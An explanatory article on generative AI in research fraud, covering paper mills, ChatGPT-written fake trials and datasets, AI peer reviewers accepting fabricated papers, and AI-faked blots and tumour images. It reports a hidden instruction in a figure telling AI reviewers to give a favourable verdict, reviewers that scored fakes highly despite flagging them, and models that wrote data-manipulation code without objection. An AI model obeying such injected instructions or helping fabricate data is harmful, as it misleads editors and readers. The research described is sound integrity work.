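# Generative AI in research fraud: fabricated data, faked images and paper mills

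## What is research fraud, and how did paper mills work before generative AI?

Research fraud is inventing, distorting or stealing research results and presenting the work as genuine. For a long time, the typical offender was a single scientist who made up measurements or retouched a photograph. Over the past two decades, businesses known as paper mills have also emerged. They produce fake or worthless manuscripts in bulk and sell them, or sell places in the list of authors. Generative AI, software that makes new text or pictures on request, reached the general public in 2022. It can produce several of the things that a forger once had to make by hand or buy.

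A language model is an AI system that produces text and code from written instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Developers train the model on a huge amount of text, and it then writes an answer piece by piece, each time adding a likely continuation. It can therefore describe an experiment that nobody ran as fluently as a real one. An image generator is trained on large collections of captioned images and makes or edits pictures from written instructions.

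### What counts as misconduct

In the United States, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct cases in research funded by the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Fabrication means making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification means manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the research record misstates the research. Plagiarism means taking another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving credit.

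To make a finding of misconduct, the department needs more than a false figure in a paper. The conduct must depart significantly from the accepted practices of the research community, the accused must have acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and the allegation must be proved more likely true than not. The 2005 version of the rules didn't define "intentionally", "knowingly" or "recklessly". Under the current version, which has applied in full since January 2026, people act intentionally if they mean to do the act, knowingly if they are aware of it, and recklessly if they go ahead with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

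Recklessness therefore depends on what the researcher knew. The Office of Research Integrity, in its *Guidance on State of Mind* (2026), warns investigating committees that sloppy practice does not establish recklessness. The view that the researcher should have taken more care is also not enough, unless the researcher knew of the risk in the particular circumstances. Committees look for evidence in emails, file metadata and successive versions of a figure. Image manipulation can be evidence of intent because it takes a deliberate act. A set of false results that all favour the author's hypothesis can also be evidence of intent.

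The institution has the burden of proof, and missing data do not automatically count against the accused. The department treats it as evidence of misconduct if researchers say they have the records but refuse to produce them, or if they knowingly destroy them after learning of the allegation. It also lets institutions draw adverse conclusions from missing records in other situations.

The definition excludes honest error and differences of opinion. It also usually excludes questionable research practices, which weaken the literature without outright invention. *Paper Mills* (Bishop, 2026) gives an example of selective reporting in which a team tests 100 pollutants for a link with health and reports only the one that showed an association, which is very likely a fluke. Another such practice is gift authorship, where someone is named as an author because of seniority or career needs rather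 than any contribution. The border with fraud is blurred because leaving out results counts as falsification if it misrepresents the research.

### Peer review, retraction and volunteer checking

Before a journal publishes a paper, an editor normally sends it to other researchers in the field, who criticise it and advise on whether to accept it. This is called peer review. The reviewers are volunteers and, as Joelving, Labbé and Cabanac explain in *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research*, they typically assume that the research is real and do not look for fraud.

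If a published paper proves unsound, the journal can retract it by publishing a notice that withdraws it from the scientific record. Joelving and colleagues put the total number of retractions at about 55,000. Some retractions correct honest mistakes, but about 67 per cent involve wrongdoing, according to a finding cited in *The quiet crisis in academic publishing* (Murray, 2026).

Volunteers do much of the checking after publication, often on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. Steven Zielske and Frank Cackowski, cancer researchers at Wayne State University in Detroit, ran experiments prompted by a 2018 paper about a little-known molecule and did not find the link they were looking for. Zielske then noticed that two graphs for different cell lines were identical. He posted his doubts anonymously in 2020 and wrote to the editor, and the journal withdrew the paper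 for falsified materials or data. Many complaints lead to no action. The cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and her colleagues identified 712 problematic genetics papers and found that 97 per cent remained uncorrected.

### The paper-mill business

*A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* (Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues, 2024) describes mills as unethical organisations that produce manuscripts in large numbers from derivative, copied or fabricated text and data. The earliest suspected mill paper among known retractions dates from 2004. By 2013 the trade was fairly open, at least in China. Reporters from the journal *Science* posed as scientists and students and approached 27 agencies there, 22 of which offered fraudulent services, according to the magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) estimates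 that suspected mill output has been doubling every year and a half.

Some customers buy a whole manuscript, while others buy a single place in the author list, before or after a journal has accepted the paper. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* reports that places cost more after acceptance, and that the first and last places cost the most. Mills also charge extra to submit the manuscript, revise it and handle all correspondence with the journal, according to *How Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology deals with fraudulent papers from paper mills* (Seifert, 2021). Seifert edits that journal, which mills targeted heavily around 2020. Mills also sell citations, because employers and ranking bodies use citation counts to judge researchers and journals.

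Prices for authorship and papers vary widely. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) collected 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses, including 7,907 offers from a Russian firm's website in October 2021. The median asking price was $788 for first author, $676 for second and $420 for fifth. At those medians, a paper with five buyers would bring in about $3,000. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of $1,000 to $25,000 per publication. The figures need not conflict, because *BuyTheBy* priced each name separately and had no Chinese seller in its sample. It also covered sellers chosen because their advertisements were easy to collect, and the advertised places may not have sold at those prices.

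Demand comes largely from people whose employers count publications. Nearly two thirds of the advertisements mention Scopus, a commercial index of journals, and some academic employers give credit only for articles in indexed journals. Hospital doctors are under strong pressure to publish. Sabel and colleagues note that Beijing's municipal health authorities require physicians to have a fixed number of first-author papers in indexed journals to qualify for promotion. Cash rewards have also contributed to demand, and Chinese universities have offered up to $165,000 for a paper in a top journal, according to the editorial *We need to talk about authorship*.

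In a survey of medical residents in southwest China in 2022 and 2023, 46.7 per cent admitted to buying or selling papers, letting others write papers for them, or writing papers for others. The question covered all these practices together, so the share who had bought a paper from a mill could be much smaller. *Authorship-for-Sale* (Dominy, 2026) lists visa applications and medical-school entry among the reasons to buy.

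Institutions that could curb the trade often gain from it. University rankings reward research output, and Achal Agrawal, founder of the watchdog India Research Watch, told Murray that most universities profit from publishing more papers. Many publishers charge authors a fee for each accepted article.

Paper mills also approach editors directly. In 2022 a company in Guangzhou wrote to Bernhard Sabel, the editor of a biomedical journal, and offered $1,000 times the journal's impact factor for each published article. The impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. For a journal with an impact factor of 2.36, the payment came to $2,360 per article. The company also promised to cite the journal in its other papers, which would raise its impact factor. Sabel played along and learned that the company claimed to have 100 full-time employees and more than 300 freelancers,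 and to produce over 100 manuscripts a month. It may have exaggerated these figures to sell its services, but it supported them with a list of 98 published papers.

Some of what mills sell does not clearly fit the federal definition of misconduct. Mainous (2025) points out in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* that mill papers do not necessarily contain false data, and that many simply have little scientific value. Brokers also sell authorship of research that others carried out in good faith. The buyer deceives employers and readers, but nobody has invented or altered a result, and the department excludes authorship disputes from its definition of plagiarism.

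### What a fake paper needs, and what it cost before 2022

A fake paper needs text, data, images, references and favourable reviews. Before 2022, fraudsters could produce references with almost no effort and crude text with little more. Fluent text, new images and complete raw data required skilled labour, and favourable reviews required contacts, bribes or invented reviewers.

Mills used templates to produce text cheaply and in bulk. A mill could take a study of one gene, keep most of the sentences and figures, and swap in another gene's name. Byrne noticed a flurry of similar articles about a rare gene she was studying, and saw that the genetic sequences in them did not match it. She and the computer scientist Cyril Labbé later screened 12,000 papers on human genes and found about 700 with wrong sequences, as Bishop recounts. A wrong sequence can also be an honest mistake, so these papers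 are suspect but did not necessarily come from mills.

Copying took equally little effort, but journals use software to check manuscripts for text that matches earlier publications. Some authors evaded these checks with tools that replace words with synonyms. These tools can garble fixed technical terms, turning "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness" and "signal to noise" into "flag to clamor". *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) gave these expressions their name, and screening software now searches the literature for them. Writing in a second language does not explain them, because authors see the standard terms in the papers they read and cite.

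When Cabanac and colleagues searched for 30 such phrases, the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches. Its median time from submission to acceptance fell from 161 days in 2018–2020 to 25 days in early 2021, which suggests that reviewers barely read the papers. The team also suspected that early language models had written some of the abstracts, so 2022 is only a rough dividing line.

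Mills needed staff to write text good enough to pass a careful reader. They employed science graduates and people with doctorates. Seifert noticed that the English in suspect papers was far better than in the emails that accompanied them, and inferred that the mills assigned their more proficient writers to the papers.

Paper mills left out raw data more often than anything else. In 2020 Seifert halted publication and review at his journal until authors supplied the original measurements behind their tables and figures. Forty manuscripts dropped out, and in almost all cases the authors never answered, despite up to ten reminders. Among authors of suspect papers who did reply, several blamed the pandemic and one said a child had spilled coffee into the computer. The lack of replies does not prove that the data never existed, but it fits a business that saved money on the parts of a paper that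 were unlikely to be checked. Anyone can invent a summary table in minutes, but inventing hundreds of individual measurements that agree with every table and look natural to a statistician takes expertise.

In biomedicine, images are often the evidence itself. A western blot, for example, tests for a particular protein. Researchers separate the proteins in a sample by size and add antibodies that attach to the one they want to find. This produces an image of dark bands, and a heavier band means more of the protein. Bands look much alike, so a forger can pass off an old blot as the result of a new experiment. Seifert found the same bands and cell pictures in unrelated papers, some of them flipped, and blots cropped so tightly that the size markers were missing. He concluded that mills assembled figures from a stock library.

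Larger-scale evidence supports him. Richardson, Hong and colleagues mapped 2,213 articles that PubPeer users had linked through duplicated images, and found that clusters of articles sharing images came out at about the same time and from the same few publishers. This pattern would be expected if mills drew on a fixed bank of images for each batch. Reusing images meant mills didn't have to run new experiments, but it left duplicates that volunteers could find.

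A mill could copy genuine citations from earlier papers or cite other papers it had produced. Citing its own papers also gave customers citations they were unlikely to get otherwise. Some authors were careless with references, and Cabanac and colleagues found citations of literature that does not exist.

Many journals let authors suggest reviewers, so mills could get favourable reviews by proposing invented reviewers whose email addresses they controlled. Seifert received some of these reviews within minutes, and they were brief and in very poor English. His editors had used the suggested reviewers only after as many as ten trusted ones had declined.

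Other mills looked for editors who would cooperate. At the journal *PLOS ONE*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues flagged 45 editors with anomalous records, 0.25 per cent of the journal's editors. These 45 handled 1.3 per cent of its articles but 30.2 per cent of those it later retracted, and 25 of them had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. The analysis cannot show whether the editors were paid, but chance is unlikely to explain such a high concentration of retractions.

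## Can a language model write a fake paper or invent a dataset that passes as real?

Before 2022, faking a paper took skilled labour, partly because it needed fluent text and complete raw data. In 2023, two teams of doctors tested whether ChatGPT could produce them. One team generated a whole research article in about an hour, and the other generated a clinical dataset in minutes. Both fakes looked genuine on a first reading, but specialists found faults in both.

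### A trial that never took place

For *Artificial Intelligence Can Generate Fraudulent but Authentic-Looking Scientific Medical Articles*, Májovský, Černý and colleagues (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT write up an invented clinical trial. The trial supposedly tested deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes implanted in the brain, on patients whose depression had not responded to other treatment. The article was 1,992 words long and included methods, results, tables and 17 references. The neurosurgeon on the team who operated the chatbot gave it only general instructions and corrected nothing from his own knowledge.

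Three specialists then assessed the article. The neurosurgeon rated it technically proficient but short for its type, and noticed that it lacked an ethics approval number. Eight of the 17 references were flawed, including four to publications that do not exist. The psychiatrist observed that the trial would have been groundbreaking, since the largest comparable studies had only 25 patients and no placebo group. He also found that the article never defined treatment-resistant depression and examined side effects in too little detail. The statistician thought the tests suited the design, but one table gave different averages from the text.

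All three specialists belonged to the team and knew that the article was fake. Their comments therefore show what a careful reader can find when looking for faults, but not whether an unsuspecting reviewer would have accepted the article. The team thought the article needed expert revision before anyone could submit it, and judged its errors indistinguishable from those a human author might make. Of two programs for detecting AI-written text, one put the probability of AI content at 48 per cent and the other returned "unclear".

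Ballester (2023) replied the same day in *Open Science and Software Assistance*, arguing that the problem goes well beyond the chatbot. Ballester believes fraud thrives because other scientists often cannot reproduce a study or inspect the work behind it.

### A dataset for a false conclusion

In November 2023 the ophthalmologists Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare published a test of whether a language model could invent raw data. They used GPT-4, which then powered the paid version of ChatGPT, with a tool that let it run statistical analyses. The model produced records for about 300 invented patients with keratoconus, a disease that thins the cornea. The records compared two kinds of corneal transplant, one replacing the full thickness of the cornea and the other only its front layers.

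The team had specified that the front-layer operation should give better results, and in the data it did. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) reports that a real trial with 77 participants found in 2010 that the two operations gave similar results for up to two years. The model had therefore produced patient-level data to support a claim that contradicts the published evidence.

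The journal *Nature* asked the biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu to examine the records. They found that some patients' names did not fit their recorded sex, that too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and that patients' eyesight before the operation had no relation to their eyesight afterwards.

Another examiner, Wjst, obtained the dataset from the team and ran his own checks, which he reported in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* He noticed that no values were missing, which he considered impossible in a real clinical study, and that some of the planned operations had taken place at weekends. The examiners agreed that the data were fake, but Wjst did not count the lack of a link between eyesight before and after surgery as a sign of it, because he would not expect a strong link.

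### Why the averages match and the details do not

A published trial usually reports an average for each group and a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were in fact equally good. For a standard comparison of two groups, the test divides the difference between the averages by a measure of its uncertainty:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

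For each of the two groups, m is the average, s is the spread and n is the number of patients. These six numbers determine the p-value, and countless different datasets share them.

Suppose someone took a genuine dataset and shuffled the results after surgery among the patients within each group. The averages, spread and p-value would stay the same, but each patient would now have another patient's result. A reader who saw only the published table could not detect the change, but a statistician with the individual records might, because the results would no longer be related to the data in the other columns.

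Real records contain patterns that come from how people collect them. The same eye is measured before and after the operation, clinics close at weekends, and patients miss appointments. A language model asked to produce a particular difference between two groups can do so without reproducing any of these patterns.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) describes an example from physics in which a model generated voltage and current measurements with natural-looking noise and the expected strong correlation. The data were still physically impossible because the relationship between voltage and current broke the laws governing the system.

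These faults are common but avoidable. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) ran 304 statistical tests on 12 datasets invented by GPT-4o, a later model, and 103 of the tests showed signs of fabrication. They then set up a version of the model to evade such tests and used it to make 12 more datasets. This time only 14 of 304 tests showed such signs, and four of the 12 datasets passed as authentic. One co-author, Wjst, had argued that a credible dataset was much harder to make than *Nature*'s report suggested.

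It is less clear whether an ordinary fraudster could do the same, because the team included specialists in detecting fabricated data. In *AI's data fakery is 'scary', but the problem is already huge*, Wilkinson told Hanson that "low-skill fabricators" commit most data fraud. If they don't know what real data look like, they can't describe them to a chatbot. Every AI-made dataset Wilkinson had seen by late 2023 would have failed even modest scrutiny. Taloni replied in the same article that his team had stopped at a first attempt, but a real forger would keep going.

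Wilkinson described the models of 2023, and newer ones need less guidance. His argument also matters only if somebody checks the records, which journals seldom do. *Evaluating a Large Language Model’s Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master’s Thesis* (2025) shows that a little work may be enough to produce a passable fake when nobody checks. In a single working session, the researchers used ChatGPT to produce papers with invented data that they thought deserved a pass on their own master's programme. Interview material was especially easy to generate. Several variables in the numerical data had unrealistic distributions, but a reader had to look closely to notice.

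### Fake papers in front of AI reviewers

In the 2023 experiments, a person operated the language model and human experts judged the results. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) automated both the writing and the judging in *BadScientist*. They built an agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps without supervision, to write papers about AI research. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and did no experiments. It invented results, drew figures from them and assembled a complete manuscript.

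The team produced six sets of papers. Each of the first five used a different way of making weak work look strong, such as reporting extraordinary improvements or choosing flattering comparisons, and the sixth combined them all. Three other OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, then reviewed every paper using a standard form, and the team averaged their overall scores.

The team set two thresholds for acceptance by having the same AI reviewers score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted about 32 per cent of papers submitted. The stricter threshold was the score at which the AI reviewers would accept roughly that share. The looser one was the score above which a paper had at least an even chance of acceptance by the human reviewers.

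Depending on the set, the AI reviewers accepted 32 to 67 per cent of the fakes at the stricter threshold and 49 to 82 per cent at the looser one. Even the least successful set was therefore accepted about as often as genuine submissions to the conference. The reviewers rated papers reporting extraordinary improvements most favourably, although such claims should raise suspicion.

In each set, at least one of the three models raised an integrity concern about 31 to 52 per cent of the papers, but the concern often had no effect on the score. The model o3 still gave scores high enough for acceptance to 26 to 52 per cent of the papers it had questioned. For o4-mini the share was 50 to 100 per cent, though that is based on only a handful of papers. A human reviewer who suspected invented results would be unlikely to recommend the paper.

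Jiang and colleagues tried to fix this by requiring each reviewer to check explicitly for fabrication. On a set of 50 real and 50 fake papers, the share that drew a concern rose from 57 to 86 per cent, but the share accepted at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28 to 44 per cent. The best detector, o3, caught 82 per cent of the fakes but wrongly flagged 45 per cent of the real papers. Overall, it was right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

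No human reviewed the papers, so these figures do not show that human reviewers would accept them. The AI reviewers could read only the manuscript and could not run code or search the literature. The writer and all the reviewers came from one company, so the reviewers may have favoured a familiar style. The experiment is most relevant to journals and conferences that might let a language model review papers unsupervised.

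### Chatbot remarks in published papers

Outside the laboratory, the plainest evidence is chatbot remarks that authors forgot to delete before publication. Chatbots often surround the requested text with remarks to the user, such as a cheerful opening or a warning that their information ends at a certain date. The opening of one article about lithium batteries included the phrase "a possible introduction for your topic", and the journal eventually retracted the article.

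For *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) searched Google Scholar for phrases typical of chatbots, read each result in context and collected 500 examples, made up of 449 journal articles and 51 conference papers. Almost half mentioned the model's knowledge cutoff date. More than half contained an "I" or "my" that referred to the chatbot.

Experts told AFP, in a 2024 report carried by the Inquirer, that such blatant cases are rare and unlikely to get past reviewers at the most prestigious journals. Glynn's collection partly supports this, since major publishers produced only 13 per cent of its journal articles. But such cases also appear in respectable outlets. Major publishers produced 88 per cent of the conference papers, and the journals in the collection that appear in a large citation database had higher citation rates than the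 rest of that database.

Retraction Watch, a website that reports on withdrawn research, keeps a shorter list, *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*. It relies on a search method developed by Guillaume Cabanac, who also helped to identify tortured phrases. In May 2026 the list had 92 numbered entries, one of them a duplicate. The entries include preprints, theses, an editorial and an encyclopedia article. The list is a collection of examples that readers can add to, so its length is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

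A leftover chatbot remark is strong evidence that someone pasted in a chatbot's output and that nobody read the passage properly before publication. If the paper does not mention AI, the author has probably also broken the journal's rules on disclosure. The remark does not show that the results are false, because an author may have done every experiment and then asked a chatbot for an introduction. A paper without such remarks may still be entirely invented, since deleting them takes seconds.

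Although the 500 papers were obvious cases, Glynn found that publishers had corrected very few of them, and often inadequately. For one article on a possible COVID-19 treatment, the journal issued a correction but left the chatbot's text in place.

### AI-written peer reviews

The Retraction Watch list also includes two published peer reviews, and one author's reply to reviewers, that show signs of ChatGPT writing. Most reviews are confidential, so researchers have had to look for indirect signs. One analysis of telltale adjectives suggested that chatbots had substantially modified up to 17 per cent of the reviews studied, according to Digital Scholarship's *Is ChatGPT corrupting peer review?* (2024). The method could not distinguish reviews that a chatbot wrote from those it only polished.

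Individual cases are hard to prove for the same reason. In *Personal experience with AI-generated peer reviews*, Lo Vecchio describes receiving two anonymous peer reviews that he believes came from a language model. He ran them through detection software and compared them with reviews he had ChatGPT write, but this evidence is circumstantial.

Some authors now write with an AI reviewer in mind. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the research-integrity investigator Nick Brown found, hidden in a figure, an instruction for any language model assessing the manuscript to give a favourable verdict. The paper had already appeared in a biomechanics journal, and the publisher retracted it. The authors evidently thought a reviewer might well use a chatbot to assess the work.

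### Where writing help ends and fabrication begins

Most use of chatbots in scientific writing is allowed and is not fraud. Glynn describes two rules that the main publishers and editors' associations settled on soon after ChatGPT's release. An AI system cannot be an author, because it cannot take responsibility for what a paper says, and authors who use one must disclose it. The human authors are responsible for every sentence, no matter who or what drafted it.

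Many authors ignore the rule on disclosure. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025), which searched the full text of 164,000 papers for declarations of AI use, concludes that journals' policies have not slowed the growth of AI-assisted writing. Including a chatbot-written paragraph without declaring it breaks a journal's rules, but it is not fabrication under the federal definition. That definition covers invented measurements, even if the author declares the use of AI and writes every word of the paper.

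*Generative AI and Medical Manuscript Integrity* (Aranovich, Abbou and Kessel, 2026) divides authors into honest researchers who want clearer prose, dishonest ones who want to deceive faster, and basically honest people who take shortcuts under pressure. The shortcuts are the hardest to classify, because an author who lets a chatbot supply references or interpret results without checking them may publish falsehoods without having decided to invent anything. Whether that is misconduct depends largely on what the author knew about the risk.

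### What has happened in real papers

Some published papers and reviews contain undeclared chatbot text, hidden instructions to AI reviewers or invented references, and several journals have retracted articles as a result. In at least one case, described in *A surge of AI-driven publications*, a predatory journal (one that charges fees without proper review) published an AI-generated article under the name of a well-known academic who had neither written nor submitted it.

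The evidence on invented data comes mainly from experiments. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) summarises what researchers knew about fraudulent articles and datasets made with language models, citing the tests by Májovský's and Taloni's teams and *BadScientist*. The evidence on altering real measurements also comes mainly from experiments. In *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026), a materials scientist reports that when he tried out language models, they wrote code for manipulating his test data within minutes and raised no ethical objection.

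Real cases of invented data are much harder to prove than cases of leftover text, because a false number carries no trace of the program that produced it. In 2026 a psychology journal retracted a survey of 1,923 adults after critics found inconsistencies and the sole author refused to share the data with the editors, Retraction Watch reports. Readers therefore could not tell whether the data were genuine, and the case did not establish that a language model had helped produce them.

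## Can image generators fake experimental evidence that experts accept?

Image generators can fake at least two common types of laboratory image well enough to fool experts. In an experiment published in October 2026, 24 researchers with PhDs judged western blots and tumour pictures, half of them altered with ChatGPT, and did no better than guessing. There is much less evidence that people have published such images as real results. A few authors have admitted using AI on a published picture, but investigators rarely establish how a suspect picture was made.

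### How a generated image differs from a retouched one

A forger who retouches images starts with real ones, and might paste a band from one blot into another or erase a band that contradicts the hypothesis. Both can leave traces. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist whose checks of published images and data have identified more than 9,000 problematic papers, lists the usual traces in *How to Identify and Report AI-Generated Scientific Images*. They include repeated blocks of pixels, marks from tools that copy one part of a picture over another, and brightness that changes in ways no real imaging setup would produce. Compressing a file also leaves a faint pattern across the image, which a pasted patch can disturb.

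An image generator draws every pixel itself. It learns patterns from its training pictures, such as how dark the bands on a blot usually are and how their edges blur, then turns random numbers into a new picture with the same patterns. Early scientific fakes came mostly from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, one program makes images while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Many later generators use diffusion. They learn to remove random speckle from pictures, and can then start with pure speckle and remove it until an image appears.

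With either method, a different random start gives a different picture. A paper mill could therefore make a new blot for every manuscript, and a search for duplicates would find no copied region or source picture. Forensic software that looks for signs of editing has the same difficulty, because a single process generates the whole image.

In *AI-enabled image fraud in scientific publications*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2022) demonstrated three kinds of misuse. A generator can invent images of an experiment that never took place. It can also make variations on a real image that look similar but differ in detail, which a forger could present as images of a nonexistent control group. And it can alter an existing image, for example by adding or removing cells.

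An altered image still has a source picture, which a reader might recognise if it has already appeared in a journal. But if the source is the forger's own unpublished blot, nobody outside the laboratory has anything to compare the altered image with.

### Why blots and micrographs are easier to fake than everyday scenes

An image generator has less to learn from western blots and many micrographs (photographs taken through a microscope) than from photographs of busy streets, and fewer chances to make an obvious mistake. A western blot is a set of dark smudges on a grey background, and many micrographs repeat similar shapes with small variations. In a street photograph, faces, hands, lettering and shadows all have to fit together.

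Viewers also know less about what a real scientific image should look like. Few people are as familiar with slices of kidney as they are with faces and streets. Even specialists expect irregularities, since real blots are often smeared or uneven.

Gu and colleagues asked medical experts to rate 800 images on a four-point scale from "definitely fake" to "definitely real". At least ten experts rated each image. The set included everyday pictures and four types of scientific image, such as stained cells and slices of diseased tissue. Most ratings of everyday pictures were at one end of the scale or the other. The experts were less certain about the scientific images, and their average rating leaned towards "real".

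### Earlier tests with specialists

Some of the first evidence came from research unrelated to fraud. The *nucleAIzer* team generated artificial microscope images to train its program to find cell nuclei. To check the quality of these images, the team mixed them with real ones and showed them to pathologists and biologists, who recognised about 57 per cent of the fakes on average.

In 2022 a team that included a computer scientist at Xiamen University tested whether three biomedical specialists could spot AI-generated western blots. The specialists saw groups of four blots, one of them fake, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Two of them picked out the fake 10 and 30 per cent of the time, according to the paper, as quoted by Mind Matters (2022). The third reached 60 per cent by noticing that the generated bands had slightly rougher edges. Advanced Science News' *Image fraud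 gets a boost from AI* (2022) reports that an undergraduate made the fakes on an ordinary computer.

In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) surveyed 816 students at German universities online. Each student saw eight real images of mouse kidney tissue and eight made with Stable Diffusion, a widely available generator. Students who had studied tissue images before classified 69.3 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 54.5 per cent for those who had not.

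Training therefore helped, but even the trained group misjudged almost a third of the images. Ten of its 526 members got all 16 right, more than luck would explain, so a few people may be unusually good at the task. The quality of the fakes also mattered. Participants fairly often spotted fakes from a model that had learned from only three real images. When the model had learned from 15, they correctly identified its fakes less often than real images.

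The "experts" in this study were mostly undergraduates, and an experienced pathologist might do better. But Hartung and colleagues had told the participants to expect fakes. A peer reviewer gets no such warning and may not specialise in the technique that supposedly produced the image.

### A test in which the fakes reversed the result

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested experienced researchers and used a much newer generator. Each fake had to change what the experiment appeared to show, which is harder than making a plausible picture.

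The team took 52 authentic images from 16 published studies. Some were western blots, and the others showed xenograft tumours, which researchers grow by transplanting cancer cells under the skin of laboratory animals. Researchers often compare the size of these tumours to judge whether a treatment works. The team used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to make a version of each image that looked similar but reversed the apparent result. For example, a protein that had increased in the original might now seem to have decreased. The team did not retouch the altered images.

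The 24 readers all had PhD-level training and more than five years' experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. They also reviewed manuscripts for journals and knew these types of image well. Their results were:

- **Accuracy**, the share of all images classified correctly, averaged 50.5 per cent. Since half the images were fake, guessing would give about 50 per cent.
- **Sensitivity**, the share of fakes that readers flagged, averaged 38.5 per cent.
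- **Specificity**, the share of genuine images that readers left unflagged, averaged 61.5 per cent.

Readers flagged 38.5 per cent of the fake images and wrongly flagged the same share of the genuine ones, a specificity of 61.5 per cent. On average, then, a reader's suspicion did not help to show whether an image was fake. Sensitivity varied widely between readers, with a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points, while accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points. Some readers were evidently more suspicious than others, but this did not make them much better at telling the images apart.

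Luo and colleagues also ran the images through three detectors that are available to the public. A detector of this kind gives each image a score for how likely it is to be AI-made, and the user decides how high a score should count as a warning. To compare detectors without choosing a cut-off, researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image:

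AUC = P(score of a fake > score of a genuine image)

Ties count as half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that scores images at random has an AUC of 0.5. The best of the three, AI or Not, reached 0.790, so it rated the genuine image as more suspicious than the fake in about one pair in five. Is It AI reached 0.733, which was not significantly different from AI or Not's result, and Illuminarty reached 0.485, no better than chance. Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, had already found free detectors unreliable on blots made with an earlier version of ChatGPT.

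The team discarded failed forgeries, so the study does not show how often an attempt succeeds. This matters less for judging the danger from a determined forger, who would also discard failures and needs only one convincing picture. The study covered only two types of image from a small number of papers, and other types may be harder to fake. The readers had no forensic training, which is normal for peer reviewers, so it is unclear how well a specialist such as Bik would have done. The detectors were designed mainly for general images, so their results are weak evidence of how software built for scientific figures would perform.

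The readers also judged the images by appearance, whereas a reviewer could compare a figure with the rest of the manuscript or ask for the original files. Luo and colleagues recommend looking for biological inconsistencies, which they say generators often produce. For instance, a band might appear at a position that does not match the protein's weight, or a tumour might have grown implausibly fast.

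Generators have certainly improved, but comparing the 69.3 per cent in Hartung's study with the 50.5 per cent in this one does not show that they have overtaken expert judgement since 2024. The two studies used different images, methods and readers, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from better technology.

### Published cases

The best-known AI image in a scientific paper fooled almost nobody after publication. On 13 February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article about sperm stem cells by three researchers in Xi'an, China. One figure showed a rat with an enormous, anatomically impossible penis, surrounded by labels that were not words. Three more figures, meant to show cell signalling pathways, contained similar nonsense. Readers ridiculed the figures, and the journal retracted the article within three days, according to a case summary from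 the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The authors had disclosed that they used Midjourney, an image generator, and the journal allowed AI tools if authors declared them. The rat was an illustration in a review article and did not show experimental results, so the case is poor evidence that AI can fake data. It does show how little attention a figure may get. One reviewer later said that he had assessed only the scientific content and that the decision to include the AI images was up to the publisher.

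In a second confirmed case, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a clinical photograph in April 2026 showing black casts from the airways of an 87-year-old man exposed to a forest fire. A measuring tape at the top showed their size. A commenter on PubPeer noticed that the numbers on the tape were out of order, and the journal retracted the item 11 days after publication. The authors admitted that they had used an AI tool to move the tape.

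One of them, Xiangdong Mu, told Retraction Watch that they had only straightened a tape placed crookedly in an emergency (*NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery*, 2026). He said the clinical content was unchanged and they had sent the journal the raw images. If so, the alteration was closer to careless tidying than to invention. But readers relied on the tape to judge the size of the casts, and neither the editors nor any reviewers stopped the picture before publication.

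A ruler also drew attention to a more serious case. In December 2025 the *Journal of Translational Medicine* published *Ferroptosis inhibition via the ROS-GPX4 axis drives microplastic-induced malignant progression* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The study examined how tiny plastic particles might make a cancer of the upper throat more aggressive, and included tests on xenograft tumours. In November 2026 internet users pointed out that rulers on two pages, showing the size of the samples, had 12 divisions to the centimetre instead of ten. They suspected that AI had generated the pictures.

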